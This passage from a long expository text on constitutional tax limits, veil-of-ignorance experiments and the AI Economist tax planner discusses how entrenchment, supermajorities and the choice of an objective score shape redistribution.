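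Waldron answers the fear of majority tyranny by distinguishing the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake. In many votes on rights, people on both sides are giving their opinion about what everyone is owed, so the vote does not divide society into those who benefit and those who suffer. The danger is greatest when the people who lose the vote also bear the burden of the result, as is often the case in votes on redistribution. When the two lower earners outvote the highest earner to raise the tax, the highest earner pays most of it.

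Waldron's argument from respect is also weaker if people vote for whatever leaves them with the most money. Giving equal weight to three opinions about justice shows respect for the people who hold them, but the reason to give equal weight to a gain of 3.3 for the middle earner and a loss of 23.3 for the highest is less obvious. A defender of Waldron could reply that most voters do have opinions about fairness, and that nobody can reliably separate these from their interests. This seems right, so how much Waldron's argument applies to taxes depends on how selfishly people vote.

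Thomas Jefferson objected to lasting rules in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation cannot bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the people aged 21 and over at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires at the end of that term. With modern life expectancy, the same calculation would give a term of more than 30 years.

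Jefferson foresaw the objection that later generations are free to repeal any law they dislike. He answered that the power to repeal would be enough only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt assemblies, and every proposal meets obstacles, so repealing a law is much harder than letting it lapse. The argument is even stronger for an entrenched law, which is deliberately made hard to repeal. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson wrote that a later majority may change any law or institution, but not the inherent and unalienable rights of man.

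In a reply quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, James Madison objected that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something in return for the improvements made by the dead. This argument justifies repaying a debt that paid for a harbour, and it works fairly well for pensions, since today's retired people paid for the schooling of today's workers. It does little to justify a permanent cap on taxes, because the cap is not a charge for anything that later generations received.

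Jefferson's proposal also conflicts with the veil of uncertainty, which depends on rules lasting a long time. A 40-year-old surgeon voting on a rule that expires in 19 years has a fairly good idea of what she will earn in that time.

A more practical objection to entrenchment is that the people who entrench a rule may get the facts wrong. Suppose that people with ε = 1 entrench a tax rate of 30 per cent because they assume that a share *t*/2 of revenue is lost, but the share turns out to be *t*. Their best rate is now 17 per cent. Behind the veil, they would value keeping the 30 per cent rate as much as a certain income of 47.1, compared with 48.3 for the best rate. A majority would correct the error, because the middle earner also bears part of the excess burden. He would now vote for a rate of one sixth, which is practically the best rate.

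Majorities do much worse when the lowest earner becomes poorer, because they may then cut the tax. The case for entrenching a rule is therefore stronger if the main risk is that voters will neglect the poor than if it is that experts have misjudged the effects of taxes. This favours guaranteeing an income over fixing a tax rate, because the legislature can then change the rate as the evidence improves.

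### Supermajorities, sunset clauses and tax rules

The most common arrangement between an ordinary law and a fixed constitutional rule is to require a supermajority, such as two thirds, for certain decisions. Many such rules apply only to tax increases. A legislature can then cut a tax with 51 votes out of 100 but needs 67 to restore it, so a cut meant to be temporary may last for decades. A rule that required two thirds for changes in either direction would make taxes more predictable without pushing them downwards.

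A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to overcome political obstacles to get their way. Jefferson wanted all laws to expire unless renewed. But a law with an expiry date may still become permanent. In 2017 the US Congress passed large cuts in personal income tax that were due to end after 2025, and it made most of them permanent a few months before the deadline.

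Sunset clauses are risky for people who depend on a transfer. If a grant lapses because its supporters cannot agree on a renewal, the lowest earner is back at 20. Combining a sunset clause with a supermajority rule for taxes is riskier still, because a minority can then end the tax that pays for the grant by waiting for it to expire.

A third arrangement is to decide separately how the government will raise taxes and what it will spend them on. Gersbach, Hahn and Imhof (2010) note in *Tax Rules* that many constitutions restrict taxes but leave governments free to subsidize small groups. Switzerland, for example, has subsidized house-owners in mountainous regions and dairy farmers whose cows eat fodder that has not been stored in silos. Gersbach and colleagues ask whether there could be a good reason to treat taxes and subsidies so differently.

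In their model, one citizen who would gain from a public project proposes it, together with the taxes to pay for it and any subsidies. The proposal passes if enough people are at least as well off with it as without it. Some income is lost in taxation. They compare four constitutions: one with no rules, one requiring everyone to pay the same tax, one requiring everyone to receive the same subsidy, and one with both rules.

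Suppose a project costs 8 per head, or 10 including the losses from taxation. Only three tenths of the population gain from it, and half of the votes are enough to pass it. The project is worthwhile only if the gains average at least 10 per head over the whole population.

| Gain to each person who benefits | Average gain per head | No rules | Same tax for all | Same tax and same subsidy for all |
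|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.6 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 20 | 6 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 40 | 12 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Without any rules, the proposer can charge the whole cost to people whose votes she does not need, so even the worst project passes. If everyone must pay the same tax, the proposer and the others who gain must pay it too. They also need another fifth of the population to vote for the project, and can win those votes only with subsidies that cancel out the tax. This raises the tax to 13.3 per head. The first project fails because it is not worth that much even to the people who benefit from it. The second project is worth that much to its beneficiaries, so it passes although it does more harm than good.

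Adding the subsidy rule stops the second project, but it also stops the third, which is worthwhile. Only projects that directly benefit a majority can now pass. A subsidy rule on its own is the worst arrangement, because the proposer wants the largest possible subsidy for herself, must give it to everyone else, and can still make a minority pay.

Gersbach and colleagues also find that tax rules encourage proposers to look for cheaper projects, since they pay part of the cost. If both rules apply, those who lost cannot use a counter-proposal to undo a project that has passed, though they can under the other constitutions. So there is a sensible case for restricting taxes more than spending, but how far to restrict spending depends on the kinds of project likely to be proposed.

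Wicksell recommended almost the opposite, that parliament vote on spending and taxes together, but he also required nearly unanimous consent. Under simple majority rule, voting on the two together lets a coalition choose who pays.

Everyone in the model has the same income, and an additional unit of income is worth the same to everyone, so moving money from rich to poor could do no good. The model therefore doesn't support a flat tax when incomes are unequal. Gersbach and colleagues expect similar results for a progressive tax if incomes differed. The benefit comes from preventing a coalition from rewriting the tax schedule each time it wants to pay for something. A country could get that benefit with steeply progressive taxes if it set them separately from spending.

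### Constitutional tax limits in practice

Germany's constitution has no explicit ceiling on taxes, but for about ten years many lawyers thought that the country's Constitutional Court had found one in it. The constitution provides that the use of property should at the same time serve the public good. In a 1995 decision on the wealth tax, the court reasoned from this phrase that the combined taxes on the income from a person's wealth should leave roughly half of that income in private hands. Lawyers called this the half-sharing principle. Judge Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde dissented from this part of the decision, objecting that the court had gone beyond the question before it.

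In 2006, the court rejected a complaint from a taxpayer who had paid more than half of his income in income tax and local business tax. It held that the constitution sets no general ceiling near one half. Taxes must still not be excessive, but the court left the legislature wide discretion over how high they should be. This illustrates Rawls's worry about courts, because the judges had derived a number from a phrase that contains none and then could not defend it as a general rule.

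A 50 per cent ceiling on the tax rate might have hurt the poor only slightly. In the three-person economy, it would rule out the rate of two thirds that the difference principle requires, but the lowest earner would have 32.5 at 50 per cent, compared with 33.3 at two thirds. The ceiling would not change the majority's choice.

The 1995 decision had a more lasting effect through its other holding, that the wealth tax violated the principle of equality because the authorities valued land far below its market price and securities at their full price. Parliament could have kept the tax by valuing land properly, but it did not revise the law in time, and Germany has not levied the tax since the end of 1996. The tax had been raising about 9 billion marks a year, or roughly 1 per cent of all tax revenue.

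American states have much more explicit limits. Gersbach and colleagues quote the Texas constitution, which requires taxation to be "equal and uniform" and since 2019 has also banned taxes on personal income. The Illinois constitution of 1970 requires any income tax to have a single rate. Pennsylvania's constitution requires uniform taxes. The state's courts have read this as ruling out higher rates on higher incomes, although the constitution allows special relief for the poor. Massachusetts used to require a single rate too, but since 2023 it has charged an additional 4 per cent on income above about 1 million dollars.

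More than a dozen states require supermajorities to raise at least some taxes. California and Nevada require two thirds of each house of the legislature, and Oregon requires three fifths. In Oklahoma, a bill to raise revenue needs three quarters of each house unless the voters approve it.

It is hard to measure what these rules do, because states do not adopt them at random. Voters who dislike taxes may both demand a limit and elect politicians who would have kept taxes low anyway. Or they may demand a limit because their politicians keep raising taxes, which would make the limit look ineffective even if it worked. In a 2000 study of the states, the economist Brian Knight tried to account for such differences and found that supermajority requirements had reduced taxes. Limits that tie the growth of taxes or spending to a formula seem to do less. In 2008, the political scientists Thad Kousser,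 Mathew McCubbins and Ellen Moule compared states before and after they adopted such limits and found them largely ineffective at reducing spending. A plausible explanation is that a supermajority rule gives opponents of a tax an immediate veto, whereas officials can often get around a formula by charging fees or reclassifying spending.

There is less evidence on redistribution. In 2024, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American research group, ranked Texas, Pennsylvania and Illinois among the ten states whose state and local taxes fell most heavily on the poor relative to the rich. Their constitutional limits probably contribute, since they rule out a graduated income tax, the easiest way to tax the rich at a higher rate. But these states also rely heavily on sales and property taxes, which their legislatures could offset with more generous credits for low earners.

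Massachusetts gives a better idea of how much revenue a single-rate clause can prevent a state from raising. The tax on high incomes raised more than 2 billion dollars in its first full fiscal year, between 5 and 6 per cent of the state's tax revenue. The state must spend the money on education and transport, so how much of it reaches the poor depends on which schools, roads and bus routes the legislature pays for.

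## Evidence on how not knowing one's position changes choices

Experimenters cannot make people forget who they are, but they can easily hide which income each person is about to receive. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked people in laboratories to choose principles or tax rates before learning their incomes, and have compared their choices with those of people who already know. (Some have also used the method to choose principles for AI assistants.) The participants are mostly students and the sums are small, but the results bear on several claims that Harsanyi, Rawls, and Buchanan and Tullock could defend only by argument.

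### Groups that had to agree on a principle

The largest set of such experiments is in Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, who report 98 of them from Canada, the United States and Poland. Five students at a time read about four principles for distributing income, took a test to show that they understood them, and then discussed which one to adopt. They could choose to maximize:

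- the lowest income
- the average income
- the average income, subject to a guaranteed floor
- the average income, subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In most of the experiments, each student then received a randomly assigned income from a distribution that fitted the group's principle. In others, the students earned money at a task, but they chose the principle before they knew what the task would be.

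Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78 per cent chose the guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average income, and one chose to maximize the lowest income, which is the difference principle as applied here. The preference for a floor was about as strong in Warsaw, under a communist government, as in Florida. In the discussions, students worried both that poor people would go hungry and that a high floor would leave little reason to work.

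The groups agreed more on the principle than on the amount of the floor. The average floor at the three North American universities was between about 10,300 and 11,300 dollars a year, slightly above the experimenters' poverty line of 10,000 dollars. In Warsaw it was 19,700. Two groups in Maryland tied the floor to mean income instead of naming a sum. Since the tax rate depends mainly on how high the floor is, agreeing to have one leaves the rate largely undecided.

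These results count against maximin and give fairly good support to restricted utility, the rival principle that Rawls found hardest to answer. They are weaker evidence about Harsanyi's view than Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest, because Harsanyi's chooser maximizes average utility and the groups could only vote on average income. The two coincide only for people who don't mind risk. Someone with ε = 0.5 wants some redistribution, so she might well pick a floor from the four principles.

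Rawls also has a defence, because he recommended maximin where the worst outcome would be intolerable, and the worst these students faced was going home with a few dollars. Frohlich and Oppenheimer raised the stakes in some experiments, but they admit that no wording could make a laboratory payment equivalent to a lifetime's wages. The students also kept in mind their prospects outside the laboratory. One of them argued against a principle because he expected to be making a great deal of money after the age of fifty.

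### Separating insurance from fairness

A person who wants a floor may be afraid of ending up poor herself, or she may think it wrong for anyone to be that poor. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated these motives with a simple game, played by 167 students in Mannheim. One player has 12 units of money and can transfer some to another player, but half of every unit is lost on the way. Transferring nothing leaves the two with 12 and 0, and transferring 8 leaves them with 4 each. The game had three versions:

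1. The student knows that he has the money.
2. The student chooses the transfer first and then learns by lot which of the two players he is.
3. The student chooses and then learns his role in the same way, but there is no second player, and nobody receives the other share.

The third version has no second player but involves the same risk as the second version, so any difference between them must come from concern for the other person. On average, students transferred 1.6 units when they knew they had the money, 3.5 behind the veil and 3.1 with no second player. They would therefore have given up most of the 3.5 units purely to insure themselves.

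The averages combine very different results for men and women. Men transferred almost the same amount behind the veil (2.8 units) as when alone (2.7). Women transferred 5.0 behind the veil and 3.7 when alone, so the other player mattered to them. Only 14 per cent of students equalized the payoffs behind the veil, 9 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women. The journal version, which the same economist published as Schildberg-Hoerisch (2010), also concludes that only a minority follow maximin.

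The transfers also give a rough estimate of ε. For a person with the utility function used earlier, the best transfer leaves the larger payoff 2^(1/ε) times the smaller one. A student who transfers 3.07 units, the average when alone, has possible payoffs of 8.93 and 1.54. Their ratio is 5.8, so ε is about 0.4. Behind a veil in the three-person economy, someone with this ε would choose a tax rate of 16 per cent, half the rate the majority sets. Only a student who transferred more than about 6.3 units would find the majority's rate too low. But attitudes to a gamble over a few euros are a poor guide to how much insurance people want against a lifetime of low income, which is a serious obstacle to using laboratory estimates of ε for tax policy.

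Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, modelled choices of this kind as a trade-off between average income and its spread, and concluded that risk aversion alone can explain behaviour behind the veil. Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian, however, found in an experiment reported in *When merit breeds luck (or not)* that people who did not know their relative income chose less selfishly, even after accounting for their attitudes to risk and their beliefs about where they would end up. The disagreement is probably about the size of a fairly weak motive, concern for others. In Hörisch's game, concern for the other player added 0.4 units to an average transfer of 3.1.

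The best evidence for the motive comes from people who have nothing to insure. In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013) asked 336 Brown University students to choose a tax rate for a group of twenty others, whose incomes ranged from 11 cents to 100 dollars in the same proportions as American incomes. The tax funded equal grants. The student choosing received about 20 dollars whatever the tax rate, minus a charge in most sessions for each increase in the tax. In the sessions with a charge, students gave up 2.25 dollars on average, and the taxes they chose reduced inequality among the others by 41 per cent.

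Students set an average tax of 49 per cent when the incomes came from a lottery and 37 per cent when they depended on a general knowledge quiz. Under both Harsanyi's formula and maximin, the source of the incomes should not matter, because only how well off people end up counts. Maximin would have meant a tax of 100 per cent, since the share of revenue lost in this experiment did not rise with the tax rate and the poorest person therefore always did best at 100 per cent. Students chose that rate in only 14 per cent of cases.

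The same students later chose taxes that would apply to themselves, first without knowing their rank in the group and then, in some sessions, knowing it. Durante and colleagues estimated from all the choices that people put 81 per cent of the weight on their own income, 15 per cent on reducing its risk, 3 per cent on the income of the poorest person and 1 per cent on the group's total income.

These percentages make concern for others look smaller than it is, because the total income of twenty people changes by many more dollars than one person's income does. The average student would give up about 2 per cent of expected income for a 10 per cent cut in personal risk, and slightly more for a 10 per cent rise in the group's total income. The average student would give up only 0.4 per cent for a 10 per cent cut in the gap between the poorest person's income and the average. On these estimates,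 insurance is a stronger reason for redistribution than fairness, and the dislike of waste is about as strong as the wish for insurance.

### Whether a veil raises or lowers taxes

Buchanan and Tullock claimed that majorities redistribute more than the same people would have agreed to in advance. The closest test is *Social Mobility and Redistributive Taxation* (Konrad and Morath 2010), which used Meltzer and Richard's model in a laboratory experiment in Munich. In each group of three, one person earns a wage of 0 per unit of effort, one earns 3 and one earns 6. They choose a tax rate and then decide how hard to work. Each receives half of the tax that the other two pay. If all three work as much as is best for them, the person with the middle wage does best at a tax rate of one third, which is also the majority's rate in the three-person economy.

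Each group consisted of one real student and two computer programs that maximized their own payoffs, and the students knew this. No student could help or harm another person, so fairness could not affect the choices. Four treatments with 24 students each varied what the students knew and how often their wages changed.

The students with the middle wage behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. In the treatment where wages never changed, they chose an average tax rate of 35 per cent, and 33 per cent in the second half of the experiment. Students who chose before learning their wage set an average rate of 20 per cent, and 23 per cent in the second half. Not knowing their wage therefore lowered the tax students chose, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect, although the size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few students.

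Two other findings make it less clear that not knowing one's wage caused the reduction. A person who cares only about average income should choose no tax behind this veil, because a tax at rate *t* reduces the expected payoff by a share *t*². Nearly half of the students roughly followed the theory. The others chose a rate close to the average of the rates they would want at each of the three wages, which is about 28 per cent. That looks more like a rule of thumb than a deliberate choice to insure against a low wage, because averaging the rates doesn't account for the fact that a high earner loses much more from a given tax than a low earner gains.

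In another treatment, students received a new wage in every round but always knew it before choosing the tax. They had no reason to choose differently from students whose wages never changed. Yet those with the middle wage set a rate of 24 per cent, and 21 per cent in the second half, about the same as students behind the veil. Konrad and Morath suggest that people whose position keeps changing notice the losses from taxation more. If so, experience of different positions can have much of the effect of a veil, even when people know their current position.

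In *Taxation and the Veil of Ignorance*, Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2003) studied limits on the power to tax in pairs where one person worked and the other set the tax. Effort fell as the tax rose, and revenue peaked at rates between 50 and 65 per cent. People who did not yet know whether they would be the worker or the tax authority restricted the power to tax more than people who did know. This supports Brennan and Buchanan's expectation that people would want such limits in a constitution, but the study used groups of two, so it did not test limits on a majority.

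Students who already know their incomes disagree sharply about the tax rate. In the study at Brown, Durante and colleagues told 147 students their ranks and let them choose a rate again. Those in the top ten places chose 21 per cent on average, and the rest chose 83 per cent. Self-interest does not explain every choice, since almost a third of the students whose own earnings would have been highest with no tax still chose a tax. But most choices came from students whose earnings would have been highest at a rate of 100 per cent, so a purely self-interested majority vote would have set that rate.

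Average taxes were higher once students knew their ranks. For incomes that depended on skill or background, the increase was about 13 percentage points. Most of this increase, which again seems to confirm the claim about majorities, disappears after allowing for the difference between the ranks students expected and the ranks they got. Half of their guesses were too optimistic, and students who expected to come first or second wanted a tax of only 3 per cent. Students had chosen low taxes beforehand partly because they overestimated their ranks, so those taxes are a poor standard for judging what a majority does later.

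Overconfidence may also explain a puzzle in *In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Bjerk 2016). In this experiment, 86 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, earned money by answering questions, at a randomly drawn rate of pay, and proposed how much of everyone's earnings to pool and share equally. Each student made proposals either always before or always after learning his or her earnings. This design avoids a weakness of the Brown study, where students may have tried to be consistent with their earlier answers.

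Among students who knew their earnings, more than 70 per cent of those above the mean proposed to share nothing, and almost 60 per cent of those below it proposed to share everything. Students who did not know their earnings proposed to share 40 per cent on average. Bjerk concludes that most people support redistribution as insurance. But pooling lost no money in this experiment, and students worked equally hard in both treatments. Anyone who disliked risk even slightly and expected average earnings should therefore have proposed to share everything, yet fewer than one in ten of the students who did not know their earnings did so.

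Insurance can explain the lower figure if students expected to do well. In the earlier notation, a person would give up *k*/2 of her expected income to escape all risk, and her best share to pool, if no income is lost in pooling, is 1 − (*μ* − *ȳ*)/*k*. With a mean of 60 and *k* = 20, someone who expects to earn 72 wants to pool 40 per cent. Students may also have feared that others would stop trying, or thought that people should keep what they earn.

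The table compares choices with and without a veil. The last row includes the study by Gerber and colleagues, which the next part describes.

| Experiment | Position known | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| Hörisch: units transferred, out of 12 | 1.6 by the person with the money | 3.5 |
| Konrad and Morath: tax rate, all rounds | 35% for the middle wage | 20% |
| Bjerk: share of earnings pooled | Mostly 0 above the mean, mostly 100% below it | 40% |
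| Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2013), in *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance*: choices of a rule that redistributes | 33% | 65% |

The effect of a veil on redistribution therefore depends on what it is compared with. People behind a veil redistribute more than people with money choose to give away, but less than people who gain from a tax would impose. Buchanan and Tullock's claim about majorities holds in Munich because the middle earner gained from the tax and taxation reduced effort. It would fail in an economy with incomes like 20, 60 and 100, where the middle earner wants no tax.

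### Whether ignorance produces agreement

Uncertainty was also expected to help people agree. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, all 76 groups that had to be unanimous and could talk for as long as they liked reached agreement, usually within half an hour. Seven other groups failed, all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly made them vote after five minutes. The only penalty for failing was that the experimenters would pick a distribution at random, so the students had little to gain by giving way.

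Gerber and colleagues found much less agreement when people chose separately. They divided 170 participants in Hamburg into groups of ten. Each person had some money to invest, with a return of 1.2, 3 or 5 for each unit. Before investing, everyone joined one of three communities within the group. Members of the first kept what they earned. Members of the second divided their total income equally, and members of the third divided theirs in proportion to how much each had invested.

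Suppose three people with different returns each invest 10 and earn 12, 30 and 50, a total of 92. Under the proportional rule each receives 30.7, because they invested the same amount, and anyone who invests less receives less. Equal division would give them the same amounts if they all invested, but each person gets back only a third of what her own investment earns. The person with a return of 1.2 would get back 0.4 for each unit she invests, so she has no reason to invest. The proportional rule therefore insures people against having a low return without rewarding them for investing less.

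Cautious people who know nothing about their returns should all choose the proportional rule, according to the theory. People who know their returns should not redistribute at all, since anyone with a high return would leave a community that shares. The choices moved in the expected direction, but less far:

| What people knew about their return | Keep earnings | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
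| The exact return | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| A rough signal | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Nothing | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Even people who knew nothing about their position were still split among all three rules after many rounds. Gerber and colleagues read this as evidence against Buchanan and Tullock's idea that more uncertainty brings people closer to unanimity. Part of the disagreement seems to come from a mistake about chance. People who had just had the highest return were more likely to join a community that shared, as if they expected their luck to turn, although each draw was independent.

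The experiment is a harsh test of the idea, because people could join a community they liked without anyone else's agreement. A constitution applies to everyone, and its drafters have to talk to one another. A fairer reading of the two sets of experiments is that not knowing one's position makes agreement possible, and that discussion and the need to agree bring it about.

Discussion can also change the choices of people who know their position. Bjerk ran a further treatment in which 40 students learned their earnings and then had five minutes to exchange anonymous messages. The share who proposed no redistribution fell from almost 35 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the share who proposed to pool half of all earnings rose from about 5 per cent to more than 25 per cent. The messages did not survive, so nobody knows which arguments worked. But the result weakens the assumption that in-period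 voters vote for whatever gives them the most money, since real voters hear many arguments about taxes.

The middle row of the Hamburg table matters most for Buchanan and Tullock, whose citizens have a rough idea of their prospects. In the working paper, a rough signal led to almost as much redistribution as complete ignorance, and the difference was not statistically significant. The uncertainty persuaded people with middling prospects to redistribute, but those with a favourable signal still chose to keep their earnings in 84 per cent of cases. The journal version, *The role of ignorance in the emergence of redistribution* (Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt, 2019), also reports more redistribution under uncertainty than under full information.

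### Interests at the Philadelphia convention

People who write real constitutions usually know what they own. In 1913, the historian Charles Beard argued that the men who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 had wanted to protect their wealth, especially their holdings of public debt, which a stronger national government could repay. Other historians attacked Beard's evidence in the 1950s, partly because many opponents of the Constitution owned the same kinds of property as its supporters.

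The economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt studied the question statistically in the 1980s. The convention recorded votes only by state, so they used delegates' notes and speeches to infer how individuals had voted on sixteen questions. They found that what a delegate owned and the economy of the area he represented both helped to predict his votes on particular clauses. They found a similar pattern in the state conventions that ratified the Constitution. Merchants and owners of public debt were more likely to vote in favour than otherwise similar delegates, and slaveowners and debtors were less likely to.

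Such estimates depend on incomplete records of both votes and property. They show only that interests made some votes more likely, so delegates may also have cared about principles. The political scientists Calvin Jillson and Cecil Eubanks argued in 1984 that the delegates divided by political principle on broad questions, such as how much power a national government should have, and by their states' interests on narrower ones, such as how to allocate seats in Congress.

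This pattern fits the veil of uncertainty fairly well, but it gives little reason to expect the veil to work for redistribution. Most of the clauses that moved money between identifiable groups were narrow, and the delegates could easily see who would benefit from them. The Constitution forbade the states to issue paper money or cancel private debts, which protected creditors, and it forbade Congress to tax exports, which protected planters who sold tobacco and rice abroad.

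Gerber and colleagues note that the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, following Beard, left the veil out of their 2010 model of constitutional choice because they thought it had no effect in practice. That conclusion may be too strong, since drafters can foresee a clause's early effects much better than its later ones. The Constitution required Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, a compromise connected with how to count slaves. In 1895, the Supreme Court relied on this requirement to strike down a federal income tax, and it took an amendment in 1913 to allow one. Delegates in 1787 could not have worked out whether their great-grandchildren would gain from these later effects.

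### How far people can foresee their incomes

Income persistence roughly measures how thick the veil is. If everyone kept the same income rank for life and passed it on to their children, even a permanent rule's effects on each family would be as predictable as those of next year's tax. If ranks changed completely at random, people would be behind a veil when choosing any rule that began after the next change.

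Bjerk uses a long-running American survey to show that people become less uncertain about their earnings over their working lives. In a separate opinion survey, support for redistribution falls with age among people with high incomes and rises among people with low incomes, much as it did in the laboratory when students learned their earnings. This evidence is only suggestive, because other things also change with age. Still, it is a problem for the veil of uncertainty argument, because the people who draft constitutions are rarely young, and the average delegate in Philadelphia was in his early forties.

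Income is harder to predict across generations. In 2014, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues used tax records of nearly 10 million Americans to compare people's incomes around age 30 with those of their parents. When two sets of parents were 10 percentile ranks apart, their children were on average 3.4 ranks apart. Children of parents at the 90th percentile reached about the 64th on average, and children of parents at the 10th reached about the 36th. Similar studies found that the same gap between parents went with a gap between children of about 1.8 ranks in Denmark and 1.7 in Canada.

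With a correlation of 0.34, parents' rank accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in children's ranks. But people can agree on a rule only if their expected incomes are close enough, and a difference of 28 percentile ranks between the children of rich and poor parents is considerable.

The three-person economy gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that each person chooses a tax rate for a child, and that the child can expect to inherit a certain share of the parent's distance from the mean income of 60. If the share is 34 per cent, the child of the earner of 120 can expect 80.4. (Applying a figure for ranks to incomes is a simplification, particularly at the top.) Suppose also that everyone would give up 10 of expected income to escape all the risk, so that *k* is 20. The formula for a person with uncertain income, *t* = 1 − *μ*/(60 + *k*), then gives these rates:

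| What the choosers know | Earner of 20 | Earner of 40 | Earner of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own incomes, for certain | 67% | 33% | 0 |
| Their children inherit 34 per cent of the distance from the mean | 42% | 33.5% | 0 |
| Their children inherit 17 per cent | 33.5% | 29% | 12% |

In the last row, all three parents prefer a tax rate of 20 per cent to none, so they could agree on it unanimously. In the middle row they could not, because the highest earner's child has too little to gain from insurance. If people were more cautious, and would give up 20 rather than 10 of expected income to escape the risk, the highest earner would want a rate of about 20 per cent even with American persistence.

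The middle earner's choice is almost the same in the first two rows, because a child who can expect to earn closer to the mean needs less redistribution but wants some insurance. Looking a generation ahead mainly brings the other two earners' choices closer to his. Brennan and Buchanan's suggestion of delaying a rule for many years would have this effect, provided people care about their children roughly as much as about themselves. A delay of five or ten years would have a much smaller effect.

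## How existing AI tax designers are given their objectives

In most of the AI tax designers built so far, the researchers chose the objective themselves. A few systems leave the choice to a language model or to a vote among the people affected. None of these AI tax designers has set a real tax. In their 2025 review, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues describe this research as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

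### Simulated workers and a planner

The best-known system is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce first released in 2020. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, describe a fuller version. Four or ten simulated workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. They differ mainly in building skill, so one worker may earn 10 coins from a house and another 30. Each run covers ten tax years, and training repeats the following steps many times:

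1. At the start of a tax year, a program called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It picks from multiples of 5 per cent, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules.
2. The workers gather, trade and build, pay tax on what they earn, and receive equal shares of the revenue.
3. The training software works out how well off each worker is, counting money as a benefit and effort as a cost. It also calculates the planner's score for the whole economy. It then adjusts the workers' behaviour to make each of them better off, and the planner's behaviour to raise the score.

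Learning by trial and error from a numerical reward is called reinforcement learning. It is unstable when the planner and the workers learn at the same time, because a tax schedule that suits the workers' current behaviour may fail once they adapt to it. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers first without taxes and then with almost random taxes. The planner began to search in earnest for a good schedule only when the workers could respond sensibly to a wide range of rates.

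As a check, they ran the method on a much simpler economy in which 100 workers each decide once how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best taxes in such an economy, and the planner's tax schedule was almost the same as the one his formula gives.

In the larger simulation, the planner did better than the formula, which ignores how one worker's decisions affect another's income. For example, when the tax on the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, which lowered the earnings of the least skilled workers, who sold those materials. Workers also learned to move income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates.

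### How the score changes the taxes

Zheng and colleagues tried two scores. The first is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled to run from 0, when one person has everything, to 1, when everyone has the same amount. The second is an average of the workers' utilities, weighted by the inverse of each worker's pre-tax income, so a worker who earns half as much as another counts twice as much.

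The first score sounds like an even compromise between two goals, but it contains a strong judgment about whose income matters. For three people, the algebra reduces to

equality × productivity = 2 × lowest income + middle income.

The highest income does not affect the objective, because another unit for the richest person raises total income by one but widens income gaps by exactly enough to cancel the gain. In a larger group, the weights on income fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. With four workers, they are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.

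In the three-person economy, this score is highest at a tax rate of 56 per cent. The second score is highest at 43 per cent, using the simulation's utility function, which has an ε of only 0.23. Earnings are fixed in this economy, so effort does not affect the result. The table also shows what happens if every utility counts equally.

| Score | Best tax rate | Final income, earner of 20 | Final income, earner of 40 | Final income, earner of 120 |
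|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities, equal weights | 10% | 23.8 | 41.7 | 113.6 |
| Utilities weighted by inverse income | 43% | 31.7 | 43.0 | 88.5 |
| Equality × productivity | 56% | 33.0 | 41.9 | 77.4 |

The weights account for most of the redistribution under the second score. A person with this utility function would choose a rate of 10 per cent behind Harsanyi's veil. The other 33 percentage points come from the decision to divide by income, which no fact about the workers determines. Dividing by income gives nearly the same result as an ε of 2 behind the veil.

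In the simulation with four workers, the planner found similar tax schedules for both scores. With ten workers the schedules diverged, and overall rates were lower under equality times productivity, the reverse of the order in the table. One likely reason is that the choice of score partly determines whether leisure has any value. If a tax leads someone to build fewer houses, the utility score counts the effort saved as a benefit, whereas productivity reflects only the lost income.

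The choice of score also affects how existing tax systems compare. Zheng and colleagues tested a simplified US federal income tax and Saez's formula. The formula always did better on weighted utility, but the US schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The planner beat the formula on both scores. With four workers, it did 8 per cent better on weighted utility and 12 per cent better on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the margins were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent.

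A tax schedule can score well and still be unacceptable to voters. Tacchetti and colleagues cite a plan from this work that has marginal rates above 50 per cent at every income and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes. The poor might still gain from such a plan, because everyone gets an equal grant, but they doubt that it would be politically acceptable. Zheng and colleagues admit that they cannot explain intuitively why the planner's schedules look as they do, which would make the schedules even harder to defend to taxpayers.

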